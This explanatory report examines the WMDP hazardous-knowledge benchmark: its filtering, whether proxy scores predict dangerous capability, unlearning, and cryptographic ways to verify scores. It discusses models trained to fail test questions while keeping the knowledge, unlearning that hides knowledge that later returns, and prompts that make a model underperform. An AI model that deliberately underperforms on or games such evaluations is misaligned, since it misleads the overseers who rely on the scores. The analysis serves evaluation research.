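The team removed 122 biology questions as sensitive, at most 9% of those it had written. It kept these questions private and used them to check whether the public ones track more dangerous knowledge.

Li and colleagues don't specify whether either of the two further experts could veto a question alone or whether both had to object. If each expert independently recognised 80% of the dangerous questions, the pair would catch 96% of them if one objection were enough, but only 64% if both had to object.

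Developers could help readers estimate how many dangerous questions a filter missed by publishing three harmless numbers: how many questions each reviewer flagged, and how many both flagged. The estimate is

dangerous questions ≈ (flagged by A × flagged by B) / flagged by both

Suppose two reviewers flag 30 and 24 of the 200 brewery questions, with 20 in common. The formula estimates that 36 questions are dangerous. Together the reviewers flagged 34, so they probably missed about two. If they had only 12 in common, the estimate would rise to 60, and they would have missed about 18. The method assumes that every flag is correct and that the reviewers work independently. If they tend to miss the same questions, the true number is higher than the estimate.

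The export-control review is harder to assess because Li and colleagues don't report whether it led them to remove anything. According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #32*, it covered the whole benchmark. It also checked for less than the expert reviews did, since information can be legal to publish and still be dangerous.

### Why the first release was larger

The first release had 4,157 questions, 489 more than the current version. The team had removed the 122 sensitive questions before that release, so they don't account for the difference. Li and colleagues' description of the dataset gives no reason for the later cut. CAIS's *WMDP Benchmark* download page shows that the question file last changed on April 27, 2024, so the cut came within eight weeks of the launch.

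The change matters when comparing scores. The model Yi-34B scored 45.8% on cybersecurity in the first version of the paper and 49.7% in a later one, though changes in the testing software may account for some of the increase. A reader who saw only the two scores might think the model had improved.

If the team removed the 489 questions because they were duplicates or had wrong answers, it could have said so without risk. Silence would be easier to defend if some turned out to be dangerous, because anyone who had kept the first file could find the deleted questions by comparing it with the second, and an explanation would give them a reason to look.

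### Stages left thin on purpose

Li and colleagues included few questions on some parts of the biology threat model because more could have helped an attacker. They added nothing specific about releasing a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, so the release stage appears mostly in questions about historical weapons and attacks. They also note that some areas of biology are too sensitive even to list in a public benchmark.

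As a result, the test measures the most dangerous knowledge least well. A model could get full marks in biology without knowing anything about the omitted areas, and knowing a great deal about them would not raise its score. Unlearning could also reduce a model's score to chance without removing that knowledge.

Coverage is uneven in the other subjects too. In cybersecurity, 1,242 questions are about finding weaknesses and building tools, and only 20 are about gathering information. The team emphasised the former partly because it is often the hardest stage for attackers. In chemistry, 127 questions are about general knowledge and 15 are about avoiding detection. A model that went from guessing to full marks on those 15 would raise its chemistry score by less than 3 points, which is within the test's margin of error of more than 4 points.

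Disclosing the gap at the release stage tells attackers that experts consider it sensitive, but attackers could easily guess that. The disclosure seems worthwhile because readers who didn't know about the gap could badly misinterpret a low score.

### Filtering ten brewery questions

Suppose the brewery team wants to write its own public proxy test. It wants to keep secret how to spoil a brewery's lager without anyone noticing before it is sold. The threat model has three stages: choosing a fault, causing it and hiding it. The team drafts ten questions, applies WMDP's rules and drops any question a reviewer objects to.

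| | Question | Relation to the secret | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What gas does fermenting yeast give off? | General knowledge | Rejected before filtering: too general |
| 2 | Which reading shows that fermentation has stalled? | Defensive knowledge | Rejected before filtering: mainly helps brewers |
| 3 | Which compound makes beer smell of butter? | Precursor | Published |
| 4 | What normally removes that compound before the beer is ready? | Precursor | Published |
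| 5 | Why does beer in clear bottles smell of skunk after a day in the sun? | Neighbour | Published |
| 6 | What happens to yeast when it gets too cold? | Component | Published |
| 7 | When must someone chill a lager to leave it smelling of butter? | The secret itself | Dropped: an expert flagged it in the first round |
| 8 | Which wild yeast is hardest to clean out of a tank? | Component | Dropped: one of the two further experts objected |
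| 9 | Which fault do brewers rarely notice before bottling? | Component | Dropped: both further experts objected |
| 10 | How does a brewer set the valve on a pressurised tank? | Component | Dropped: the valve is on an imaginary export-control list |

Four questions survive. Question 9 was the only one about hiding a fault, so the public test doesn't cover that stage at all.

The filter also missed a leak. The answers to questions 3, 4 and 6 reveal that a compound called diacetyl causes the buttery smell, that yeast normally reabsorbs it, and that cold makes yeast dormant. A reader who combines these facts can work out the answer to question 7, which is to chill the beer before the yeast has finished. Each fact is harmless enough to pass the filter by itself, and WMDP's experts also judged questions one at a time.

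The team could check for such leaks by giving some brewers the public questions and answers, then asking them the removed questions. If they do better than brewers who haven't seen the public set, the public set gives too much away. The 122 private biology questions would allow the same check on WMDP, though only people already cleared to see them should take part.

Removing every leak of this kind would make the test less useful. Questions 3, 4 and 6 are good proxies because a model that knows all three answers could probably work out the seventh. Public questions that are more closely related to the secret also tend to give more help to someone looking for it.

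### What full release made possible

Because WMDP's questions and answers are public, outsiders can recompute a score, judge the questions, rerun the test or base a new one on it. Inspect Evals, a UK government library of AI tests, includes a version of WMDP that lets anyone run each subject's test with a single command.

Critics can also base their objections on the questions themselves. *Token Buncher* (2025) points out that much of WMDP is harmless specialist knowledge. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, thought many of the questions resembled those in a science quiz. They could not have made that criticism of a private test if they had seen only its score.

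Full release also makes comparisons between models easier to check. On the chemistry questions, Meta reported 64.6% for its coding model and 65.9% for Qwen3-Coder, each with a margin of about 4.5 points. The difference could be due to chance, but anyone can download both models and the questions and make a more precise paired comparison. If the test were private, they would have to ask Meta for the correlation between the two models' results.

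WMDP has become a standard target for unlearning. Researchers try to push a model's score down towards 25%, the score expected from guessing, without damaging its other knowledge. Li and colleagues' method, RMU, reduced the biology score of a small model called Zephyr-7B from 63.7% to 31.2%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad academic test, fell by only one point, to 57.1%. But on MMLU's virology questions it fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, so RMU had removed ordinary virology as well. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) still describes WMDP as a test for unlearning, with Zephyr-7B as the starting model. Using the same questions and model lets researchers compare a new method with one from two years earlier.

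Public answers also make it easier to cheat. Someone could train a model to fail these 3,668 questions but keep most of the underlying knowledge. Li and colleagues designed RMU to work without the test questions, although for biology their training data included papers that the questions came from. Readers have to trust that other researchers kept the questions out of training too.

### What the questions still give away

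An attacker probably learns little from any single WMDP question, because the team removed the ones that experts flagged and much of the remaining material is easy to find online. The set as a whole is more of an attention hazard, because it shows which subjects experts considered worth testing.

The biology questions reveal much more than the six published headings they fall under. *RippleBench* (2025), a study of how unlearning affects related knowledge, derived 584 topics from the questions, or 503 after removing duplicates. Li and colleagues admit that WMDP "may inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use" and offer their filtering as the remedy. Filtering removes dangerous answers, but each remaining question still indicates its topic.

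The map is a poor guide for an attacker, though, because it leaves out some of the most sensitive areas, mixes harmless topics with worrying ones and doesn't rank them. Someone with all 503 topics but no expertise would still have to do most of the searching.

SecureBio, which helped write WMDP, was more cautious with a collection of scientific papers for unlearning research. The collection included the papers behind the biology questions. Applicants had to name their institutions and collaborators and agree not to share the collection further. The papers were already in PubMed, a public database, so the restriction mainly hid which ones had been selected. It probably achieved little, because the public questions already reveal much of that selection. The form also told applicants to send an email if the files hadn't arrived within 24 hours, which suggests that nobody was checking applications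 very thoroughly.

WMDP can no longer be withdrawn, since the CAIS page shows about 25,700 downloads of the question file. Its topics will remain useful to an attacker for as long as the underlying science does, but its value for measuring new models has faded much faster. Ho and Berg found by June 2025 that leading models had largely reached its ceiling. The release still seems justified, given how much of the material was already public and how much unlearning research has relied on WMDP. But a harder replacement would probably have to use more specialised knowledge, so the same filters might not make it safe to publish.

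## Whether proxy scores track hazardous capability

A filtered test like WMDP leaves out the most dangerous questions, so its scores are useful only if they predict how a model would do on those questions. They must also predict this better than scores on a general test of subjects like history and mathematics, because otherwise the general test would be enough.

### What a proxy has to predict

Suppose the brewery team has its 200 secret questions and two candidates for a public test. Proxy A asks textbook questions about beer. Proxy B asks filtered questions that are closely related to the secret ones. The team gives all three tests to six models, along with a general knowledge test that never mentions beer:

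| Model | General test | Proxy A | Proxy B | Secret test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 48% | 49% | 43% |
| 2 | 50% | 61% | 49% | 42% |
| 3 | 60% | 67% | 58% | 57% |
| 4 | 70% | 74% | 72% | 69% |
| 5 | 80% | 77% | 76% | 68% |
| 6 | 90% | 93% | 86% | 81% |

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is 1 if they rise together perfectly, 0 if they have no such relationship and −1 if one falls perfectly as the other rises. The correlation with the secret test is 0.94 for proxy A, 0.99 for proxy B and 0.96 for the general test, which has no brewing questions. Despite its high correlation, proxy A is therefore a worse guide to secret brewing knowledge than the general test.

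A partial correlation removes the influence of general ability. The team uses the general scores to predict each model's scores on the proxy and on the secret test, and then correlates the errors in those predictions. Model 2, for example, scores 6 points lower on the secret test than its general ability predicts. It also scores 4 points lower than predicted on proxy B, but 3 points higher on proxy A, so only proxy B picks up its weakness. The formula gives the same answer directly:

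r(PS given G) = (r_PS − r_PG × r_SG) / √((1 − r_PG²)(1 − r_SG²))

Here P is the proxy, S is the secret test and G is the general test. The partial correlation is 0.78 for proxy B and zero for proxy A.

Prediction error is easier to interpret because it is in percentage points. The best straight-line prediction of the secret score is typically off by 3.8 points when based on the general test, 4.7 points when based on proxy A and 2.4 points when based on proxy B. Adding proxy A to the general test leaves the error at 3.8 points.

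The team could publish all these figures without revealing any secret questions. But with six models, chance alone would produce a partial correlation at least as strong as 0.78 about 12% of the time. The team would need about 30 models for an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.5.

### WMDP's test on 122 withheld questions

Li and colleagues ran a much smaller check on WMDP, their own benchmark. They gave Zephyr-7B their 122 withheld biology questions before and after unlearning with RMU. Both times, the model's accuracy on the private questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones. They concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

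This is weak evidence, mainly because it consists of two points. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so as long as both scores fell, the correlation had to be exactly 1. The two points also come from the same model, so they don't show whether WMDP would rank different models correctly.

The private set is also small, with 122 questions. At Zephyr's original accuracy of 63.7%, the standard error is 4.4 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 8.5 points. After unlearning, a private score of about 31% would be compatible with a true score anywhere from 23% to 39%. A model could score near the bottom of that range by guessing, but a model scoring 39% would still know about a fifth of the answers and guess the rest. "Similar accuracy" therefore doesn't show whether a model has lost all the sensitive knowledge or kept a useful part of it.

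RMU is also imprecise for this check. It halved Zephyr's score on ordinary virology questions too, so it would probably have lowered the score on almost any set of virus questions, dangerous or not. The private questions were originally written for WMDP, so they test slightly more sensitive knowledge in the same style. Nobody tested the model on the most dangerous knowledge, which WMDP avoids altogether.

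Li and colleagues could have strengthened the check with little extra work. They had already tested GPT-4 on the public questions, along with two larger open models before and after unlearning. Testing those models on the private set as well would have raised the number of data points from two to seven, and the scores would not have revealed any biological information.

### How much of a score is general ability

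A few months later, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Center for AI Safety, measured how closely WMDP follows general ability. It combined each model's results on 12 standard tests into one general ability score, using the combination that captured the most variation between models, about 71%. It then calculated how well each safety test's ranking of 26 chat models matched their ranking by general ability.

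The rank correlations with WMDP accuracy were 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. The paper reports them as negative because it counts a low WMDP score as safer. For comparison, it cites a correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams meant to measure the same thing.

Squaring the correlation of 0.875 gives 0.77, so general ability accounts for about three quarters of the variation in the biology rankings. The rest reflects everything else that distinguishes the models, including any specialist knowledge of dangerous biology.

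Ren and colleagues take the result as a sign that more capable models have more potential for misuse. That may well be true, since a model that is better at everything is probably better at dangerous biology too. But the same correlations would appear if WMDP were, like proxy A, a general ability test with biological vocabulary. Only scores on withheld questions could show whether WMDP tracks hazardous capability, and the study had none.

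Intervening in a model can change its WMDP score independently of its general ability. RMU, for example, halved Zephyr's WMDP biology score but barely changed its MMLU score. WMDP is therefore more informative for comparing one model before and after a change than for comparing two different models.

### Answering without reading the question

Some WMDP scores also reflect skill at multiple-choice tests. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for guessing. The brewery question about buttery lager could also be answered this way.

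They discovered this while testing a safeguard for open-weight models. They had trained several models from scratch on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology, and needed to check whether the models lacked that knowledge. To find questions that a model could answer without it, they showed three existing models only the four answer options. The models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. Memorisation can't easily explain the highest score, because that model's reported training data ended before WMDP's release.

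All three models chose correctly on the same 405 questions, or 32% of the test. If their successes had been unrelated, this would have happened on only about 179 questions, so the shortcuts are concentrated in particular questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed all 405 to create a "robust" subset of 868. The correction changes the results considerably:

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
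|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on unfiltered data | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

The strong filter appears to remove 13 points' worth of knowledge on the full test but removes only 8.5 on the robust questions. It also looks more effective than the weak filter on the full test but slightly less effective on the robust subset, although that last difference is small enough to be chance.

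The published figures contain a small error that doesn't affect the conclusion. The strongly filtered model's two subset scores correspond to 199 and 301 correct answers, a total of 500 out of 1,273, so the published 39.9% should be 39.3%.

The robust subset is an improvement. The published percentages imply that the same three models would score 27% to 34% on it when shown only the answer options, which is close to guessing. These scores are low partly because the researchers chose which questions to remove based on what these models got right. A fourth model might still find shortcuts in the remaining questions. Some of the 405 removed questions may also test real knowledge, since a model that knows enough biology can sometimes recognise the only true statement among four.

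O'Brien and colleagues also tried a version without visible options. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own, using 1,076 questions that still make sense without listed options. Their filtered models scored no better than chance in this format, although they had scored about 34% on the robust multiple-choice questions. Evaluators checking whether a model has lost its knowledge should therefore use more than one format.

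### Scores near the ceiling

Ho and Berg also object that WMDP tests hazardous knowledge in a "textbook-like fashion". They consider the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative because its questions are about fixing experiments that have gone wrong and depend on tacit knowledge, practical know-how experts find hard to put into words.

Leading models also score so high on WMDP that it has little room to measure improvement. The three open models that Li and colleagues used for unlearning in 2024 scored 64% to 75% in biology before unlearning. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports 87% to 88% in biology, 83% to 85% in chemistry and 79% in cybersecurity, where there was still some room to improve. Some of the biology questions probably contain errors, so Grok 4 may be closer to the highest achievable score than it appears.

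The two versions of Grok 4 show how a nearly saturated test can hide differences. On the text-only part of the virology test, the web version scored 71% and the version for business customers 60%, while on WMDP biology they scored 88% and 87%. The virology gap may be partly due to chance, since the text-only part has only about 100 questions, but WMDP is so close to saturation that it could hardly have shown an 11-point gap.

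WMDP is still in use despite this. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and its model card for Grok 4.6 each have a section on it. The Grok 4.6 card also covers the virology test and other practical biology tests.

### From answering questions to laboratory work

Even a proxy that perfectly predicted scores on the withheld questions would not measure how much a model helps someone do something dangerous, because answering a dangerous question is different from giving that help. The best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions.

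The researchers assigned 76 people at random to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off. The researchers had chosen these models partly for their high scores on biology benchmarks. Everyone worked alone, with a harmless virus, on five tasks resembling steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

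The main measure was success in all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about three quarters of the time (p = 0.759).

However, so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the low rate that occurred, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. The result is therefore good evidence against an enormous benefit but weak evidence against a moderate one.

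Other measures do suggest a modest benefit. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among those who attended at least 90% of the sessions, the difference was significant. The AI group also had more people completing 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

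The participants may not have got the most out of the models. They had only four hours of AI training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, and the models often gave wrong answers about which DNA and materials to use. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate, since newer models and tools may help more. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which could be major obstacles for a real attacker.

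AI made a much larger difference in a study of computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). The study was small. Ten participants answered written questions, alternating between working with and without AI, and 47 typically did one programming task each. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

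These results are less contradictory than they look. Most of the computer-based tasks were benchmark questions, so it isn't surprising that people who could consult a model with high benchmark scores did well on them. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, warn against comparing the two estimates directly because the studies measured different kinds of work. They also cite the argument, from a later analysis, that assessments like the laboratory trial understate the risk by exaggerating how much tacit knowledge matters. For now, high proxy scores are good evidence that a model can help a novice answer similar questions, but weak evidence about how much it would help with laboratory work.

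### Why a low score is stronger evidence than a high one

A model needs knowledge to give an attacker most kinds of help, but knowledge alone isn't enough. A model that fails a good proxy probably lacks the knowledge, but one that passes may still be unable to use it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a high WMDP score may not be able to combine its knowledge into the steps needed to make a weapon. xAI similarly cautions that a high score means greater capability, "not necessarily increased risk".

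The brewery test can put numbers on this. Suppose that 20 out of 100 models could really help a saboteur, and that 19 of these 20 pass the public proxy. So do 40 of the 80 harmless models, because they know the facts but give poor practical advice:

| | Models that pass | Dangerous models among them | Models that fail | Dangerous models among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before saturation | 59 | 19 (32%) | 41 | 1 (2%) |
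| After saturation | 96 | 20 (21%) | 4 | 0 |

Before testing, the chance that a given model is dangerous is 20%. A fail lowers this to 2%, while a pass raises it only to 32%, so the test is most useful for the reassurance a fail provides. The second row shows the results after saturation, when almost every model knows the textbook facts. Hardly any models then fail, so the test rarely provides that reassurance, and a pass raises the chance only to 21%.

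This has already happened with the leading models. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI used to say that their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities, but now say that the most powerful ones might have them and that safeguards would prevent misuse. The *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic's assessment now focuses on help for experts. A quiz on specialist facts can't measure that.

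A harder proxy can stop being reassuring long before models get full marks. SecureBio reports that a pre-release OpenAI model scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than every expert who took it. The test can still show which models are improving, but a developer could hardly cite that score as evidence that its model knows too little to be dangerous.

Low scores can also mislead, especially after someone has tried to suppress a model's knowledge. Zephyr scored 31.2% after unlearning, well below the 46% that anyone could get by always choosing the longest answer. A model that had lost only its dangerous knowledge should still have been able to use that shortcut, so RMU may have damaged its general ability to handle such questions. Li and colleagues concede that RMU may hide knowledge more than remove it.

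O'Brien and colleagues showed that hazardous knowledge can return after circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. The method produced low scores at first, but further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid its effect. The same training didn't produce this knowledge in models that had never been trained on the hazardous text. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so readers need to know how its developer achieved a low score and whether the score stays low after further training.

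Even the filtered models did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, so a low score without a search engine doesn't mean the model would be useless with one. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who could find the right passage could also read it without the model's help.

### The case for keeping proxies

The alternatives are too slow to replace proxies. The laboratory trial ran from June to August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. Two of the developers released new models during the trial. Marshall and colleagues note that such trials are also expensive and ethically constrained, whereas developers can run a proxy test automatically on every new model. Ho and Berg criticize benchmarks but consider them the only kind of evaluation whose results are easy to compare over time and between companies.

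Proxies also remain useful for weaker models. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 43% on the robust questions, high enough for the test to show clearly what filtering had removed. Differences in general ability were also unlikely to distort their comparison, because the models had the same design and amount of training, and the filtered ones did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. WMDP is probably best used today for controlled comparisons like this one, with the robust subset and a second question format. It is much less useful for certifying that a leading model is safe.

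The private questions could also make the public ones more useful. Whoever holds WMDP's 122 private questions could run them on 30 models of varied ability, including some unlearned and filtered ones, and publish the partial correlation and the prediction error. WMDP's users would then know how well public scores predict private ones, and an attacker would learn almost nothing from the two numbers.

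## Hashed answers, commitments and proofs of a score

The public WMDP benchmark contains only questions judged safe to release. Cryptography lets evaluators disclose some information about a dangerous test, such as the questions with the answers hidden, evidence that nobody has changed the test, or a proof that a model earned its score.

### What a hash is

A cryptographic hash function is a program that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The standard function SHA3-224, for example, always produces 56 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the hash to the file, or to find two files with the same hash, so a hash can identify a file without revealing its contents.

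Websites use hashes to check passwords without storing them. A site keeps the hash of each password, hashes whatever a user types at login and compares the two. Thieves who steal the hashes have to guess passwords and hash every guess. They could save time by hashing common passwords in advance, so sites add a different piece of text, called a salt, to each password before hashing it. Two people with the same password then have different hashes, and the thieves must hash their guesses again for each person.

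### How a hashmark works

Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed treating the answers to a dangerous test like passwords. A hashmark is a benchmark with readable questions and hashed answers. An auditor puts it together in four steps:

1. Several experts write questions with short answers. They hash each answer, using the question as the salt, and send the auditor the questions and the hashes.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions, without the hashes. The experts answer those they feel confident about, hash their answers in the same way and return them.
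3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered, and any question on which their hashes disagree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and hashes. Anyone can then put the questions to a model, hash its answers and count the matches.

The auditor can tell from matching hashes that the experts agree, without reading their answers. If five brewers all name diacetyl as the compound that makes beer smell of butter, their five hashes match. But if one writes "2,3-butanedione", the chemical name of the same compound, that brewer's hash looks nothing like the others. If each brewer had an 80% chance of choosing the usual name and spelling, all five hashes would match on only about a third of the questions (0.8⁵).

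The experts could agree on rules beforehand, such as writing common names in lower case. But the answer to a question like how to rescue a stalled fermentation has no single correct wording, so a hashmark will test names and numbers more than practical know-how. It also gives no partial credit, and a model that adds one unnecessary word gets no mark.

With a hashmark, outsiders can rerun the test on any model they have access to, but they can't easily check the answer key. A brewer whose answer doesn't match can't tell whether the key is wrong or just worded differently.

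### Guessing the answers

Hashing protects only answers that are hard to guess. It would not protect the brewery test in its current form, because an attacker could hash the four options for each question and see which one matches.

Bricman suggests making each guess expensive with a deliberately slow hash function called argon2id. At the suggested setting, one core of an ordinary processor computes about one hash per minute. The team could also remove the options and ask for short answers, so that an attacker would need a list of candidates. The table shows the longest each search could take:

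| Candidates per question | One question, one core | One question, 1,000 cores | All 200 questions, 1,000 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the published options) | 4 minutes | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| 100 (a model's best guesses) | 1 hour 40 minutes | 1 minute | 20 minutes |
| 10,000 (a list of brewing terms) | 7 days | 10 minutes | 33 hours |

The salt stops an attacker from reusing hashes between questions, but it doesn't slow any of these searches, because the attacker can read the question and add it to every guess. Each hash also needs 100 MiB of memory, which makes specialised chips less useful, but 1,000 cores would still need only about 100 GB in total.

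An even slower hash would help against long lists of candidate answers. Suppose each hash took one core an hour, and a core cost five cents an hour to rent. A developer would pay $10 to mark 200 answers, while an attacker with 10,000 candidates per question would pay up to $100,000 for the whole key. But if the attacker used a language model to cut each list to 100 candidates, the maximum would fall to $1,000.

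Bricman acknowledges this problem, but replies that a model which finds the right answer in repeated attempts arguably already had the knowledge, to a limited extent. That is only partly convincing, because having the right answer somewhere among 100 guesses is very different from knowing which guess is right. A saboteur without the hashes would have to try the guesses on real beer, whereas one who had them could use a computer to find the right guess in under two hours.

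The problem will also get worse as models improve and need fewer guesses. A hashmark is most informative about models that sometimes know the answers, and those same models make its hashes easiest to crack.

### Readable questions and unchecked scores

The questions in a hashmark remain an attention hazard. Bricman cites a report that al-Qaeda became interested in biological weapons only after its enemies repeatedly expressed concern about how simple such weapons were to produce. Hashing might also attract people who enjoy breaking codes.

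One suggested remedy is to mix in decoys. If only 20 of the 200 brewery questions were dangerous, an attacker wouldn't know which ones were worth cracking. But the total score would mean much less, because a model could get 180 questions right without knowing any of the dangerous answers, or get only 20 right and know them all. The auditor could keep a private list of the 20 and score them separately, but only if developers reported their results question by question.

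The protocol doesn't stop a developer from lying about its score. A developer could report 40% for a model that scored 80%, or crack the hashes and claim a perfect result. Bricman accepts that hashmarks are useful only to people who want to know what their own models can do. Outsiders can catch a lie about a model that anyone can download, but hashmarks don't make an unreleased model's score any easier to check.

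### Committing to a test in advance

Hashes can also show that nobody has changed a test. A commitment is a hash that someone publishes now in order to prove later what a file contained. The brewery team could use one like this:

1. Before testing the model, the team puts the questions, the key, the prompts, the 60% threshold and the rule for inconclusive results into one file.
2. It adds a long random number, hashes the file and publishes the hash somewhere with a reliable date.
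3. It runs the test and publishes the score.
4. It shows the file to an outside brewer, who hashes it and compares the result with the published hash.

If the team had quietly raised the threshold to 65% to make a score of 62% look safe, the hashes would not match.

The random number prevents guessing. If the file contained only the score from a single run, there would be just 201 possibilities, and an ordinary computer could hash them all instantly. The random number works like a salt, except that the team keeps it secret until it shows someone the file.

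The team could also commit to each question separately, so that it can reveal some without revealing the rest. It would hash each question with its own random number, then hash the results together in pairs until only one hash remained, forming a Merkle tree. The team would publish the final hash, and could later prove that any one question was in the test by revealing it along with its random number and at most eight other hashes. If lottery numbers decided which questions to publish, the team could not swap a bad question for a better one after the draw.

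A commitment is no evidence that the test is good, since a team can commit to 200 trivial questions. It also doesn't prove that the team chose its threshold before seeing the score. A published hash shows that the file existed by the time of publication, but the team may have run the test before then. Publishing the hash before the model has finished training would largely rule that out. The team could also publish three commitments, with thresholds of 50%, 60% and 70%, and later open only the one that suited it. Readers should therefore ask for a complete list of a developer's commitments and an explanation for each one it never opens.

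Most dangerous tests will never be safe to reveal publicly, so an attester has to check them. The hash still lets the attester state exactly which file they read, and lets a second attester confirm that they read the same one. An investigator could also use the hash to check the unredacted originals that California requires developers to keep.

### Anthropic's hashes of unpatched flaws

Anthropic has used commitments on a large scale for software flaws. In April 2026, it announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, over 99% of them still unpatched. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that withholding the details made some of their claims hard to verify. They published SHA-3-224 hashes of documents describing some of the flaws and exploits for them, and promised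 to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

A hash alone is weak evidence that the flaws exist because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, the hashed files "could be empty". Until Anthropic releases the files, the hashes mainly show that it is willing to risk being caught in a false claim. The hashes themselves reveal nothing about the flaws, but their labels give attackers some information. For example, one group of hashes is labelled as a smartphone lock-screen bypass, so attackers learn that such a flaw exists but not which phone has it.

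Anthropic now also keeps a public ledger, which held 7,349 hashes on November 2, 2026. It reveals each flaw in stages:

| Stage | What the public sees |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic reports the flaw | The hash and a commitment date |
| After the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
| After the disclosure period ends | Also the name of the software and the type of flaw |

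Withdrawn entries stay on the list, marked as withdrawn, so readers can see how many findings Anthropic has dropped. This makes it harder to reveal only the successes. The dates are less reliable, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. A saved copy of the page is better evidence of when a hash appeared.

The best evidence that the flaws are real comes from people who have read the reports. According to Anthropic, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 (94%). Anthropic had sent another 3,225 straight to maintainers without outside review.

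Commitments suit software flaws particularly well because the details of a flaw, unlike an answer key, need to stay secret only until users have installed a patch. Publishing them after that does little harm and lets anyone check them against the hash.

### Proving a score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. For the brewery test, the statement might be "The model with this hash got 124 questions right on the test with that hash." Bricman suggested in 2023 that such proofs might one day stop developers from misreporting their scores. South, Camuto and colleagues then built a system that worked for small models, described in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). A zkSNARK is a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check.

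The system works roughly as follows:

1. The developer converts the model into a long list of equations, one for each small step of its arithmetic, and publishes a hash of its weights.
2. It runs the model on each question as usual and records the numbers at every step.
3. For each question, it generates a proof that the recorded numbers satisfy the equations and that the weights match the hash.
4. It bundles the proofs together, or makes one more proof that all of them are valid and that the marks add up to the stated score.

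If the developer bundles the proofs, anyone checking them can see every answer the model gave. The extra proof in the last step takes more computation but can reveal only the total score. Either way, the weights stay secret, but the proof reveals the general type of model.

South and colleagues assumed that the test questions were public. For a hazardous test, the questions and answer key would have to be secret too. This is mathematically possible, but whoever generates the proof needs both the model and the questions. A developer that wrote the test would already have both. If an independent evaluator wrote it, one side would have to trust the other with its secrets, or both would have to trust secure hardware.

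Even a perfect proof would leave several ways to mislead readers:

- **The prompt.** The proof would be just as valid if the prompt told the model to answer badly. The prompt should therefore be in the committed file, where an attester can read it.
- **Repeated runs.** A developer could run the test many times and prove only the lowest score. It can't do this if someone else chooses the random numbers that determine the model's answers.
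- **Tools.** The brewery model had a search engine, and a proof about the model's arithmetic doesn't show that the search results were genuine.
- **The released model.** The developer could prove the score of one model and sell another. South and colleagues suggest letting customers challenge the developer to prove that a particular reply came from the tested weights.

Correct grading is easy to prove for a multiple-choice test, which only requires comparing letters. If an AI model marks written answers, the developer also has to prove the grader's work, and no such proof can cover a human grader.

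### Cost and model size

In 2024, South and colleagues demonstrated their method on simple classifiers, image models and small language models. Researchers have since produced proofs for much larger models, but most of these cover individual replies, not a test score.

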